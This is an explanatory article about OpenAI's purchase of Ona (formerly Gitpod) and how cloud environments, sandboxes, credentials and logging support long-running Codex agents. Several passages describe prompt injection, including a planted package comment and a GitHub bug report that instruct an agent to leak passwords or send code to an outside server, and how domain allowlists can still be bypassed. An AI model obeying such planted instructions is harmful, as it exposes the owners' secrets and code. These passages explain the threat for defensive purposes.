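# OpenAI's acquisition of Ona and the cloud environments in which Codex agents run

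## What a coding agent needs in order to run

On 11 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy Ona, a German company formerly called Gitpod that supplies programming workspaces on remote machines. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Plans Ona Purchase to Transform Coding Agents* (2026) reported the plan the same day. According to Ona's announcement, the sale required regulatory approvals, and the two companies would remain separate until it closed. The deal closed on 10 August 2026. OpenAI said it was buying Ona to give Codex, its coding agent, secure cloud environments that outlast a single session, so that a job can run for hours or days without the user having to stay at the machine where it began.

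A coding agent is an AI system that reads and changes code, runs commands and checks the results over many steps. OpenAI offers its coding agent, Codex, as a desktop app, a command-line tool, an extension for code editors and a cloud service. Unlike a chatbot, which can do its job by returning text, a coding agent also needs a computer to work on, and the Ona deal is mostly about providing that computer.

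### Model, harness and environment

A working agent has three parts. The model is the trained AI system that chooses the next step. It takes in text and produces text, but cannot open a file by itself. The harness is the software around the model that keeps its context, passes its commands to tools and returns the results. The execution environment is the computer, with its files and tools, where the commands run. According to OpenAI's *Architecture*, part of its developer documentation, that environment can be a laptop, a remote sandbox, a Docker container or a function on Amazon's cloud.

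Suppose a test that checks discounted prices in a shop's software begins to fail, and a programmer asks Codex to fix it. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026), who helps build the command-line version of Codex at OpenAI, describes what that version's harness does next. It assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools the model may request, a description of which folders are writable and whether commands have network access, the current folder, and finally the programmer's request, then sends the prompt to the model.

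The model's reply contains either a message for the user or a request to use a tool. Here it is a request to run the test. The harness runs the command in the environment, collects the output (the result was 100 instead of the expected 90), adds it to the prompt and queries the model again. The model's next requests are to read the file with the discount function, then edit one line, then run the test again. Once the test passes, the model returns a message with no tool request, and control goes back to the programmer.

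ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes a similar repair and says the harness decides when the loop is done. Bolin explains more exactly that the loop ends when the model stops requesting tools. Under the usual settings, though, the harness does stop to ask the user for permission before a command reaches outside the project folder or onto the network.

The model keeps no memory of the job between requests. Bolin explains that Codex resends the conversation each time, partly to support customers who do not want OpenAI to store their data. If the conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in at once, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. The repaired line of code is in a file on the environment's disk, and the closing message only describes the repair. A failure can therefore destroy either the conversation or the code without affecting the other, depending on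 where each is stored.

The model, the harness and the environment can run on different machines. When a programmer runs Codex on a laptop, the harness and the environment are on the laptop, and OpenAI runs the model. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) describes an arrangement in which OpenAI also runs the harness, and the developer chooses where the commands run. Ona documents a third arrangement, in which the open-source Codex harness runs inside an Ona environment and calls an OpenAI model.

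*Scaling Managed Agents*, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how the company first put everything except the model in a single container, including the harness, the environment and the record of the session. If the container failed, the session was lost. Anthropic then moved the harness and the record out, so that the harness handles a dead container like any other failed tool call and the model can ask for a new one. The move also let the model start before a container was ready, which cut the median wait for the first piece of a response by roughly 60%.

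An agent can also run without an environment. In OpenAI's harness, it can still answer questions and call outside services, but it has no built-in shell for running commands and no tool for editing files, so it couldn't fix the failing discount test.

### Containers, virtual machines and sandboxes

A container is a group of programs to which the operating system gives a separate view of files, processes and the network. It shares the machine's kernel (the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware) with everything else running there. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor divides the real hardware among virtual machines. Containers generally start faster and use less memory than virtual machines, so some suppliers use microVMs, which are virtual machines cut down to start quickly.

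A sandbox is any execution environment with restricted access to files, networks and other systems. Either technology can provide one, and so can rules that the operating system applies to a single command. Codex relies on such rules on a laptop. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it uses Seatbelt, a mechanism built into macOS, and the tools bwrap and seccomp on Linux. By default, commands have no network access and can write only inside the project folder, where the directory with the version history is read-only. Bolin points out that this sandbox covers the shell tool that comes with Codex, while tools from outside servers that the user has connected must enforce their own limits.

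Claw Times, a small AI news site, ranks the kinds of isolation by how strongly they separate the agent from the machine beneath it. Docker containers are weakest, separating only processes. Next is gVisor, a substitute kernel that handles a container's requests before they reach the real one. MicroVMs are strongest, with separation at the hardware level. The site is a thin source, but its ranking fits how these systems work. A malicious program in a container can reach the host by exploiting a flaw in the shared kernel. In a virtual machine, the same exploit gives the program control of only the virtual machine's own kernel, and it needs a second flaw, in the hypervisor, to reach the host. The rules on a laptop belong near the container end, since they also depend on the host's kernel.

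Product descriptions do not always make clear which kind of isolation a customer gets. Anthropic gives each hosted cloud session of Claude Code, its coding agent, a fresh virtual machine. OpenAI says the Codex cloud service runs in isolated containers, but cloud suppliers often put containers inside virtual machines, so the description alone does not show how strong the isolation is.

Strong isolation does not protect what is inside the environment with the agent. A container may keep a bad command from wrecking the programmer's laptop, but the command can still delete the copy of the shop's code inside the container. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a development container with Codex's own restrictions switched off, a malicious project can send out anything available in the container, including Codex's credentials.

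### What the user loses by disconnecting

Suppose the agent has corrected the discount function and started running all the shop's tests, which takes forty minutes. The programmer shuts her laptop and goes home.

If everything was running on the laptop, the tests stop partway when it goes to sleep. The corrected line is saved on the disk, and Codex normally saves the conversation too. OpenAI's glossary has a separate term, "ephemeral session", for a run that does not save its state. She loses the evening, when the tests could have been running, and any network connection that drops while the laptop is asleep.

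Tests in a temporary cloud container carry on because they run on a remote computer, but work can be lost when the container is deleted. For example, according to OpenAI's guide to the sandboxes it hosts for developers, files last from one exchange to the next for as long as the sandbox exists, and the service sends signals between exchanges to keep it alive. If those signals and all other activity stop for an hour, OpenAI may delete the sandbox, and developers cannot change that limit. Files in a designated output folder survive because OpenAI publishes separate copies of them at the end of each exchange. A correction anywhere else in the workspace is lost unless the agent has already sent it to the team's code repository.

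Daniel Vaughan's *Codex Cloud Task Application* (2026) describes how the earlier Codex cloud cached containers for up to 12 hours so that later tasks would start faster. Any change to the setup scripts or secrets cleared the cache, so it was not a reliable place to store unfinished work.

A persistent environment keeps its files and state after the user disconnects. One way to build one is to pause the machine and keep it. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes a similar approach for Claude Code. After a few minutes without activity, the virtual machine pauses with its files saved, and the user's next message restores it. But Anthropic may reclaim a paused machine, and someone who reopens the session after that gets a fresh one. Another way is to store the state elsewhere and rebuild the environment from it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer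 code execution* (2026) reports that OpenAI's toolkit for building agents takes snapshots and, after losing a container, continues from the latest checkpoint in a new one. The programmer would then lose whatever happened after that checkpoint. Files are easier to restore than running programs, so a database that was running for the tests will often need a restart.

A reusable environment, by contrast, is a saved setup of code, tools and settings from which each new task gets a fresh workspace. CodeReport Global's *OpenAI Codex Cloud* (2026) makes this distinction for the current Codex service, where the saved setup includes the repositories, installed packages and access settings. VeitB's post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Meet the all new Codex Cloud* (2026), gives the benefits as less setup and faster starts. The programmer's next task would therefore begin with the shop's code and packages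 in place, but without her correction, unless someone had merged it into the repository. OpenAI's hosted sandboxes have a similar feature called templates, which OpenAI says "save configuration, not a running workspace".

Whether the agent keeps working while the user is away depends on where both the environment and the harness run. If the environment is in the cloud and the harness is on the user's laptop, a forty-minute test run may finish overnight, but the harness can't pass the result to the model until the user opens the laptop in the morning.

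### Why companies care whose cloud it is

Many companies rent the machines that run their software from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The machines belong to an account in the company's name, and its staff decide what runs there and who can log in. Inside the account, they usually set up a private network called a virtual private cloud (VPC), where they tend to keep internal databases. Machines on this network can reach one another, but machines on the public internet can't reach them unless the company allows it.

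This can decide whether an agent can do the job at all. If the discount test reads prices from an internal database, a container at OpenAI cannot run it without some route into the shop's network. Anthropic's first design had the same problem, so customers who wanted Claude to work inside their private clouds had to connect their networks to Anthropic's or run Anthropic's harness themselves. Ona addressed this with customer-controlled execution, which OpenAI singled out in its announcement. The agent's commands run inside the customer's own cloud account while the model runs at the supplier.

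Even when the customer controls the environment where commands run, some code goes to OpenAI. When the model requests a file, the harness puts the file's text into the next prompt, as in Bolin's loop, and that prompt goes to OpenAI wherever the command ran. The databases and the rest of the repository stay in the customer's environment, except for whatever the agent reads or prints.

An agent also needs credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that prove to a system that the holder may use it. Programs in an environment can generally read the credentials stored there, and an agent runs many programs. The standard worry is prompt injection, in which text in a file or web page leads an agent to follow an outsider's instructions. For example, a comment planted in a downloaded package might tell the agent to find the shop's database password and send it to an attacker. Anthropic's original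 design kept credentials in the same container as the code that Claude generated, so an attacker only had to get Claude to look through the container.

Companies can give the agent a scoped credential, which permits only named actions and often expires soon. Anthropic's engineers think this is not enough on its own, because it relies on guessing what an increasingly capable model cannot do with a limited token. According to OpenAI's security guide, Codex's cloud containers are stricter and remove secrets before the agent starts, so the agent cannot leak them but also cannot run tests that need them. Anthropic offers a compromise called network secrets, which are credentials that a proxy adds to outgoing requests so that the agent can use them without reading them. They work only for services that accept connections from the internet, which excludes the shop's internal database. When customers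 supply their own environment, OpenAI advises separating users or workloads, because agents that share an environment share its files and credentials.

Logs matter most after something has gone wrong. Ona argues that large companies look slow because a bad change can expose sensitive data or break a customer's work. A bank investigating such a change wants to know which commands ran, on whose authority, and what they contacted. The bank can record much of this itself on its own machines, but on a supplier's machines it depends on the records the supplier chooses to provide.

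OpenAI says customers who connect their own machines to its harness must start them, reconnect them after a failure, shut them down and save any files they want to keep. Ona sold software that did much of this work inside the customer's account.

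## From Gitpod to Ona: cloud workspaces for programmers become workspaces for agents

From 2018 to 2025, Ona's software was called Gitpod and gave human programmers ready-made remote workspaces, or cloud development environments. When the company turned to agents, these workspaces already provided most of what a coding agent needs from a computer.

### The first Gitpod

According to Gitpod's *By Developers For Developers*, Sven Efftinge, Moritz Eysholdt and Jan Köhnlein founded TypeFox in Kiel, Germany, in 2016. The company made its money from consulting and custom programming tools, and Gitpod was its first product. According to ADTmag's *Gitpod Open Sourced* (2020), TypeFox unveiled Gitpod in April 2018 and opened a public beta that August.

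Installing the right compilers, packages and databases can take a programmer hours when she joins a project, and her setup may still differ from her colleagues'. *Gitpod* (Eysholdt, 2018) describes an alternative in which she clicks a button on a GitHub page, such as a bug report or a proposed change, and Gitpod starts a Docker container in the cloud with the project's code in it. A code editor called Theia, which TypeFox started with Ericsson, then opens in her browser. Gitpod later added prebuilds. Efftinge told the technology news site VentureBeat that the service watched the repository and did the setup whenever someone pushed a change, so it was finished before anyone opened a workspace.

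In August 2020 the company released Gitpod's code under the AGPL, a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. Efftinge and Landgraf (2020), in *Gitpod is now Open Source*, called the release a relief because Gitpod had been their only closed-source project.

Sources disagree about when Gitpod became a separate company. VentureBeat gives 2019, but Niggehoff's *Double-digit million sum for Gitpod* (April 2021) describes the company as less than a year old. The list of founders also grew. Speedinvest's *Ready-to-Code* (2020), a post by one of the investors, names the three from TypeFox and describes Johannes Landgraf as a recent arrival in charge of sales. SiliconANGLE's *Open-source developer platform startup Gitpod raises $25M* (2022) calls Landgraf co-founder and chief executive. Efftinge had by then moved to a technical post.

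Gitpod raised its first outside money in October 2020, $3 million from a group led by Speedinvest, with Crane Venture Partners and Vertex Ventures US (Gitpod, 2020). In April 2021, *Next Chapter for Gitpod* (Efftinge and Landgraf, 2021) announced $13 million in a round led by General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm. Tom Preston-Werner, a co-founder of GitHub, led the third round, which raised $25 million in November 2022. The three rounds add up to $41 million, but SiliconANGLE, citing the database Crunchbase, put the total at $14 million, which is less than the third round alone. General Catalyst called the 2021 round a Series A, while Gitpod used that name for the 2022 round.

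Efftinge and Landgraf predicted in 2021 that by 2023 disposable cloud workspaces would be as common as automated building and testing, but this didn't happen. In *The future of writing software happens in Cloud Development Environments (CDEs)*, which announced the third funding round, Landgraf (2022) conceded that writing software had never moved off local computers.

### Why Gitpod left Kubernetes

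For six years Gitpod ran on Kubernetes, a widely used system for spreading containers over a pool of machines. Gitpod's chief technology officer, Christian Weichel, and the engineer Alejandro de Brito Fontes then explained why the company was giving up Kubernetes, as InfoQ's *Gitpod Flex* (2024) reported.

Much of the trouble came from putting several workspaces on one machine. A programmer's workspace sits nearly idle, then suddenly needs a lot of processing power, for example to compile a program. Gitpod could not predict these bursts, so one person's build made another person's editor lag. The company wrote software that readjusted each workspace's share of the processor second by second. Even with fixed shares, a compiler could take so much processor time from the editor in the same workspace that the user was disconnected. Restoring one workspace's files could also tie up the disk and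 stall the other workspaces.

Security was an even harder problem. Programmers expect to install system packages and run Docker inside their workspace, and both normally require administrator rights. Granting those rights in a plain container is dangerous because the container shares the host's kernel. Gitpod used a Linux feature that makes someone an administrator inside the container but an ordinary user outside it, then had to build workarounds for files, networking and Docker itself. Weichel concluded that Kubernetes suits "well controlled application workloads, not unruly development environments". The company also tried microVMs and liked their isolation, but did not make them its main system.

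In January 2024 Gitpod began building a replacement called Gitpod Flex, which it shipped that October. Flex kept one idea from Kubernetes: the customer declares the desired result, and the software keeps adjusting the machines until they match it. On Amazon's cloud, each Ona environment is now its own virtual machine, so a runaway build can no longer take processor time from other environments, as it could when they shared a Kubernetes node. This isolation matters at least as much for agents as for programmers, because agents install packages and start heavy test runs, and several may do so at once.

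### How a runner builds a workspace

Under Ona's system, the shop with the failing discount test would have two setup files in its repository. `devcontainer.json` describes the container to build, including its programming language, tools and editor plugins. `automations.yml` lists tasks to run and services to start, such as a test database. If a repository lacks these files, Ona's agent can write them, rebuilding the environment until the setup works.

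According to Ona's *Architecture Overview*, a management plane and runners do the rest of the work. The management plane is a set of servers that Ona operates for sign-in, settings, policies and coordination. Runners create and manage environments and handle everything that touches the code. Ona operates some runners under the name Ona Cloud. Customers on its Enterprise plan can install runners in their own Amazon or Google cloud accounts, which takes 30 to 60 minutes with Ona's templates.

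When the shop's programmer asks for a workspace, the system works roughly like this:

1. The management plane identifies her, applies the company's policies and passes the request to the runner.
2. The runner starts a virtual machine inside the company's private network.
3. It copies the repository onto that machine, using credentials that the runner stores and the management plane does not hold.
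4. It builds the container from `devcontainer.json` and delivers the passwords and keys that the project needs.
5. It starts the listed tasks and services, and she or an agent can begin.

Doing all this from scratch can take minutes on a large project. A prebuild runs the setup daily and saves a snapshot of the disk, which new environments start from. In April 2026, Ona made "warm pools" generally available for Amazon runners (Ona, 2026). These pools keep virtual machines running with the snapshot already loaded, which cuts the wait to about ten seconds. The customer pays Amazon for keeping these machines running.

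The management plane sends requests and policies to the runner, and the runner sends back status reports. For example, the runner tests its network connections every five minutes, and Ona shows the result on its dashboard. On Amazon's cloud, this traffic can use a private link that avoids the public internet. Customers on Amazon's cloud can also have people connect to their environments through the customer's own load balancer instead of Ona's central gateway.

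The repository and its credentials stay on the runner's side. Since April 2026, the Amazon runner has also stored agent conversations and the text of any files the agent has read in a database in the customer's account. Customers who agree to send Ona performance measurements get a copy of each transmission in their own storage, so they can check what was sent.

A company that owns the runner still relies on Ona's servers to sign people in and to coordinate the machines.

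OpenAI's announcement praised Ona for "persistent" environments. An Ona environment survives when the user disconnects, but the user is meant to discard it when the task is done. This is compatible with Gitpod's earlier philosophy. In 2022 Landgraf argued that every task should get a fresh environment, because long-lived ones accumulate small changes until no two are alike, which makes them brittle. While the product was still called Gitpod, Ona introduced a rule that archived an environment after seven days without activity, and users could have archived environments deleted one, two or four weeks later. A job of several days fits within that rule, provided the company's own time limits allow it.

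### Credentials and logs

Unlike Codex's cloud containers, Ona's environments kept secrets available to the agent while it worked, so it could run tests, including the shop's discount test, against real databases. However, a successful prompt injection could expose those secrets.

Ona's controls limit how much such a program could find. An administrator can attach a secret to the whole organisation or to one project, and a user can keep one for her own environments. Ona recommends delivering secrets as files rather than environment variables, because programs pass environment variables to other programs they start and may write them into crash reports. Personal secrets are unavailable while a container image is being built, because other project members will reuse that image.

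For some systems, the environment doesn't need a stored key. It can use a standard called OIDC to issue a short-lived token that proves its identity, and Amazon or Google will accept the token under rules the customer has set. A thief would have little time to use the token. When an agent connects to an outside service such as the project tracker Linear, it acts with the permissions of the user who linked the account. It can't exceed that user's access, but an agent that only needs to read one ticket may still be able to edit all the user's tickets.

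Ona relaxed one of these limits. Service accounts are identities that automated jobs use and that aren't tied to a particular person. Their tokens originally lasted at most 90 days, but Ona later let administrators issue tokens that never expire. These are convenient for scripts that get little maintenance, but much more dangerous if they leak.

For enterprise customers, Ona said it logged every action by a person or an AI, and it created a role that lets auditors read the logs without changing anything. Logs can expose secrets, so on 8 May 2026 Ona began removing Amazon keys, GitHub tokens and similar credentials from programs' output before it reached the logs. On 28 May it added a way to record or block attempts to read particular files. Both are basic protections for a machine on which an agent works unsupervised, and Ona added them only weeks before OpenAI announced the purchase.

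### From a code editor to a fleet of agents

Gitpod renamed itself Ona on 2 September 2025, according to the company. It had already used the name for an agent that wrote setup files for its customers. Ona (2025) said that programming was moving from typing towards deciding what to build and reviewing the result, and that the company had outgrown a name it associated with an online code editor. The site InfoQ (2025) contrasted Ona's offer to run agents for whole teams with GitHub's Copilot and Codespaces, which it saw as aids to individual programmers. It also reported that some users of the forum Hacker News mocked the announcement.

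The new product put an agent in the same kind of environment programmers had used. A person could give the agent a task from a phone, watch it work, and open the editor to take over. Each task got its own environment, so ten agents could work on ten bugs without overwriting one another's files.

In November 2025 Ona launched Automations, which are saved jobs with several steps. A step can give the agent an instruction, run a script, or open a pull request, which is a proposed change for colleagues to review. Users can start a job by hand, schedule it, or have it run whenever someone opens a pull request.

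Suppose the shop's owner has 60 repositories that use an outdated payment library. One automation can open an environment for each, have an agent replace the library, run the tests and propose the change. Ona later raised the limit to 500 projects or repositories per trigger.

Administrators can cap how many of these actions run at once and in total, and can forbid particular commands. They can also limit how many environments each user runs and how long an environment may exist. The caps are more reliable protection because they limit damage and spending even when nobody foresaw the mistake. A list of forbidden commands covers only the dangers someone has thought of, and an agent that can write scripts can often get the same effect another way.

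Until April 2026, agents in automations got stuck when they tried to ask a person a question, because nobody was there to answer. Ona then made the system reject such questions immediately so that the agents would carry on. If the instruction about the payment library is ambiguous, the agent has to guess, perhaps 60 times, and a person may not notice until the pull requests arrive.

### Claude first, then Codex

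Ona's own agent ran on Anthropic's Claude models. Ona's 2025 setup instructions used Claude Sonnet 4, and customers could connect through Amazon's model service, Bedrock, through Google's Vertex AI, or with a key from Anthropic. Ona then moved its agent to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 as they came out. By mid-2026, Ona's guide for customers with their own Anthropic key (*Anthropic*) listed Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5.

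When Ona announced these connections, it overstated their privacy by telling customers that their code and prompts would never leave their network. With a key from Anthropic, prompts go to Anthropic over the internet. With Bedrock or Vertex, the model runs on Amazon's or Google's machines, although many customers had already trusted one of those companies with their code.

Customers could use Ona's environments without Ona's agent, for example by opening them in Windsurf, an editor with a built-in AI assistant. Ona's agent read project instructions from AGENTS.md, a file that several companies' coding agents use, so a team could switch between those agents without rewriting its instructions.

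Ona added a Codex Agent built on OpenAI's open-source harness, but it is unclear when, because Ona does not date its documentation and has changed it more than once. In one version, Ona limited the agent to Ona Cloud, where users could also connect a ChatGPT subscription to pay for the model, according to Ona's *Codex*. In another, Ona's *Codex Agent*, the agent runs on Amazon and Google runners and is available on the cheaper Core plan and above. By November 2026, users needed the Enterprise plan to start new Codex sessions from Ona's dashboard.

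Codex first appears in the dated release notes for Amazon runners on 25 June 2026, two weeks after the acquisition was announced and more than six weeks before it closed. Customers could evidently run Codex on Amazon runners before OpenAI owned Ona, but it is not established whether they could do so before OpenAI agreed to buy it. A 14 May note about displaying an agent's "goal status" may be an earlier sign of Codex support, since Ona later used "goal" for a Codex feature. The notes don't show when Codex became available on Google Cloud.

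### How many people used it

Ona gave a figure of 2 million developers when it changed its name, and OpenAI repeated it when announcing the deal. The company's own counts began at 200,000 in August 2020 and had reached 750,000 by November 2022.

The early counts were of registered developers, so they probably include many people who tried Gitpod only once. In late 2024 the company claimed 1.5 million users and thousands of development environments a day. Even 9,000 environments a day would be fewer than one for every 160 users.

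Ona reported that weekly agent sessions had grown 13-fold between the start of 2026 and June. It did not publish the starting number, so the growth could be from 100 sessions to 1,300 or from 100,000 to 1.3 million. Automations also make sessions a poor measure of how many people use the product. If each repository counts as a session, one customer who schedules a job across 100 repositories every weekday adds 500 sessions a week without adding any users.

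Ona said its customers included the oldest bank in the United States, one of Europe's largest drug companies and one of Asia's largest sovereign wealth funds, but it did not name them. It did name Kingland, a software company that joined it for a public session in September 2025 on using Ona in production. When it announced its new name, Ona also claimed that recurring revenue from large customers had quadrupled in a year, again without giving a starting figure, and that customers were getting four times as much done. It said its agent had contributed 72% of the lines of code merged in one week, but that figure covers only Ona's own engineers using its product.

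The release notes contain a more modest sign of real use. In May 2026 Ona doubled the processors and memory of its large Amazon runners because some had been overloaded while managing hundreds of environments at once.

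## Where Codex ran before the deal, and where it fell short

While Ona was running agents on machines in its customers' cloud accounts, Codex normally ran either on the user's own computer or in a temporary container on OpenAI's machines. On the user's computer, it had access to their files, tools and network connections, but it stopped when the computer went to sleep. In the container, it kept working while the user was away, but it had access to very little. Between April 2025 and June 2026, OpenAI added several ways to start and supervise Codex, but with nearly all of them, Codex still ran in one of these two places.

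### From the terminal to the phone

Codex began in April 2025 as the Codex CLI, a command-line tool that programmers start by typing `codex` in a terminal. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI把Codex“拆开卖了”* (2026), a Chinese account of the product's history, OpenAI published the tool's code around the time it released its o3 and o4-mini models.

OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* announced the cloud service on 16 May 2025, as a research preview for customers on the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. Users typed tasks into ChatGPT, and Codex worked on each one in a separate container that already held a copy of the user's repository. Users could start several tasks at once, but they couldn't correct the agent while it was working, and it had no internet access. On 3 June OpenAI opened the service to the cheaper Plus plan and let users switch internet access on.

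The Codex desktop app came out in February 2026, and Codex had more than 5 million weekly users by June, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026). The app brought local and cloud work into one window. Users picked a mode for each session, which Codex calls a thread. Local mode worked directly in the project folder. Worktree mode made a second working copy of the repository, so that two agents didn't overwrite each other's files. Cloud mode sent the task to a container at OpenAI. Local and Worktree modes both ran on the user's own computer, so only Cloud mode let the agent keep working after the user closed the laptop.

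On 14 May 2026 OpenAI released a preview of Codex in ChatGPT's phone app. Users send instructions and approvals from the phone, while the commands still run on the connected computer. Neowin's *OpenAI is bringing Codex to the ChatGPT mobile apps* (2026) reported that Remote SSH became generally available the same day. This feature let a company run Codex on its own server through SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote machine.

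### Inside the cloud container

An early June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Codex Manual* describes the cloud service just before the deal. A user first connected her GitHub account and created an "environment", OpenAI's term for a repository's saved settings: a setup script, passwords, and a rule for internet access. She had to create the environment by hand on the website because, as Vaughan points out in *Codex Cloud Environments*, Codex had no command for creating or changing one.

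When a programmer submitted a task, Codex created a container and copied in her chosen branch of the repository. By default the container started from an image called `universal`, which Vaughan says contained Ubuntu 24.04 (a version of Linux), Python, Node.js, Rust, Go, Swift, Ruby, PHP, and tools for C and C++. OpenAI published the image, so she could test her setup script on her own machine before paying for a cloud task.

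The setup script then installed whatever else the project needed. For common package managers such as npm and pip, Codex could do this automatically. The script had internet access and could use secrets, which OpenAI stored with extra encryption. For example, a company could give the script a token for its password-protected online package store. Codex removed secrets before the agent started, but ordinary environment variables stayed in place for the whole task. If a user saved a password as a variable, the agent could read and leak it.

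After setup, Codex cut off internet access unless users had allowed it. Users could allow every site, their own list of sites, or a preset list of about 70 domains that mostly supply packages and code. They could also limit the agent to requests that fetch data, which blocked the usual methods for sending it.

OpenAI illustrates the danger with a GitHub bug report containing an instruction for the agent to run a command that sends the project's latest commit to an outside server. The command fails if internet access is off or limited to the preset list, which doesn't include that server. But the list does include GitHub, where anyone can open an account and store files, so the list makes an attack harder but not impossible.

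The agent worked in the loop that Bolin describes and finished with an answer and a diff, a list of the lines it had changed. Users could turn the diff into a pull request or ask for more changes. From the command line, they could also request up to four separate attempts at the same task.

The 12-hour cache stored the container as it was after the setup script ran. A later task started from that state, switched to the right branch, and ran the user's maintenance script, if there was one, to update packages that had changed. Colleagues on Business and Enterprise plans shared this cache, so one person's edit to the setup script could slow down everyone's next task.

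The cache did not help everyone. In *How to properly utilize Codex VM cache*, an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, a programmer complained that changing a few lines took 15 minutes even with caching, because Codex kept repeating a setup that often took 13 minutes or longer. Another user reported similar problems, but two complaints are too few to tell how common they were.

The manual also said Business customers would get "larger virtual machines" for cloud tasks, so the containers probably ran inside virtual machines. It is not clear whether each task was isolated in its own virtual machine.

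### What a local session could reach

If the user gave permission, a session on her computer could use the company's private network, the tools she had installed and any outside services she had connected. With a Chrome extension, Codex could also work on sites where she was signed in, such as Salesforce or an internal company tool. The cloud container had no access to those logins.

OpenAI had also built features for long jobs that run locally. The command `/goal` gives Codex an objective to pursue until it finishes, pauses or needs an answer. Automations start tasks on a schedule, and one type returns to the same conversation every few minutes, for example to check whether a long test run has ended. But an automation could work on a local project only if the computer was on, the Codex app was running and the project was on the computer's disk.

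The phone preview also depended on the user's computer. According to OpenAI's *Remote connections*, users lost remote access if their Mac went to sleep or lost its network connection, or if Codex closed. A MacBook with its lid shut stayed available only if it was plugged in and attached to an external display. For longer work, OpenAI suggested an always-on Mac or a remote machine reached through SSH. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires AI agent orchestration startup Ona* (2026) presented this dependence on the workstation as the problem that Ona's sandboxes solved.

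### A three-day upgrade at a bank

Suppose a bank wants Codex to upgrade the framework under its payment service. The bank keeps its software packages in an internal store and has a test database for payments. Only machines on its private network can reach either one. The security team must approve new packages, and the database team must approve any change to the database's structure. The job should go like this:

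- Monday: Codex downloads the new packages and gets the service to compile. At 5 p.m. the engineer sends the list of packages to the security team, which approves it at 9 the next morning.
- Tuesday: Codex repairs the code that the new packages broke. At 6 p.m. it starts nine hours of tests against the test database.
- Wednesday: Codex fixes the failures and proposes a change to one database table. The database team approves it, and Codex applies the change to the test database, repeats the affected tests and opens a pull request.

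Monday's work goes well on the engineer's laptop, which is on the bank's network. She lets Codex use that network to reach the package store. The work can wait overnight for the security team because the files and the conversation are both on her disk. The security team can't approve the packages inside her Codex session, since the phone feature requires the same ChatGPT account as the computer, so they tell her their decision and she passes it on to Codex.

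The laptop session fails on Tuesday evening when the engineer shuts the laptop at 6:30 and goes home. The tests stop and the connection to the database drops, so on Wednesday she has only half an hour of the nine hours of test results she needed. She could have left the laptop at the office, plugged in and set not to sleep, if the bank allows that. The job might then have finished, but an automatic restart or an expired network login during the night would have stopped it.

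The cloud container could stay on through Tuesday night, but it fails at the first download on Monday morning because the bank's package store isn't on the internet, where the setup script could reach it.

Suppose the bank gives the store a public address and protects it with a token. The setup script can now download the packages, but upgrades tend to involve trial and error. Codex installs one version of a package, finds that it conflicts with another package, and needs a different version. By then the token is gone, so the engineer has to correct the package list and run the setup again, perhaps several times.

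The cache also expires before the security team replies, because it lasts at most 12 hours and the team takes 16. The engineer can save the edits by opening a pull request before she leaves on Monday, but on Tuesday Codex has to install the packages again in a new container.

On Tuesday evening the container can't reach the test database, and even if it could, Codex has removed the password. The setup script could create a small database inside the container and fill it with invented payments. Many tests would run on that, but the bank still wouldn't know whether the upgraded service works with its own test data.

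A better option before the deal was for the bank to put a server on its private network and connect Codex to it through Remote SSH. That server could reach the package store and the database, and it would stay on at night. OpenAI doesn't say in its instructions whether a task started this way continues after the engineer's laptop disconnects. She could avoid this uncertainty by logging in to the server and starting the command-line tool there, in a terminal session that stays open after she disconnects.

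Codex could already do this job on the bank's own machines, but the bank's staff had to set up the server, install Codex, control who could log in and clean up after each task. With 60 services to upgrade, they would need to repeat this work many times or let agents share a machine and its credentials. Ona's runners created a separate machine for each task automatically.

### How long Codex tasks last

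OpenAI justified the purchase partly by saying that Codex's most valuable work now takes hours or days instead of minutes. A year earlier, it had said cloud tasks usually took 1 to 30 minutes. Willison (2025) put the wait at about 8 to 10 minutes in *OpenAI Codex*, a note written on launch day.

OpenAI first claimed much longer runs in September 2025, when it said that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 with extra training for coding, had worked alone for more than seven hours at a time during testing. SiliconANGLE (2025) repeated the figure the same day. The figure shows that Codex could run for that long, but not that it often did.

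OpenAI also published much better data in June 2026, in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which measured the total time Codex worked for each user per day. On 11 June, the day OpenAI announced the deal, the median among OpenAI employees who used Codex was 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock.

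These totals are per person, so they don't show how long one task lasts. A total of 2.5 hours could be ten 15-minute tasks. The totals also leave out any gap of more than 30 minutes between the model's responses, mainly to exclude time when Codex was waiting for the user. That rule would also exclude the shop's forty-minute test run from the earlier example, so the figures may miss some of the work that benefits most from a persistent environment.

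OpenAI's employees are also unusual in having no limits on their Codex use. Johnston and colleagues found much lower daily totals among customers. About two-thirds of customers never had two agents working at once during the week they examined, whereas 28.6% of OpenAI's employees had five or more at some point.

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reported that 25.6% of sampled individual users gave Codex at least one task in May 2026 that would take a person more than eight hours. Johnston and colleagues put the share at 2.1% in December 2025. A language model estimated these times, and OpenAI warns that they are directional rather than exact. More importantly, they are estimates of how long a person would need, and Codex may need far less time.

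In a preliminary experiment in *AgentTime* (2026), Codex with the GPT-5.5 model had to rebuild existing programs, work that could take people hours or days. Codex stopped after 17.5 minutes on average, and its longest run was 38 minutes. Its programs passed 60.5% of the tests, so it was fast partly because it stopped before everything worked. Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 averaged 85 minutes on these tasks and passed 65.1% of the tests.

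Ordinary requests take even less time. *TraceLab* (2026) measured Claude Code and Codex sessions and found a median response time of 38.3 seconds. 90% of responses took at most 6.4 minutes, and 99% took at most 43.9 minutes.

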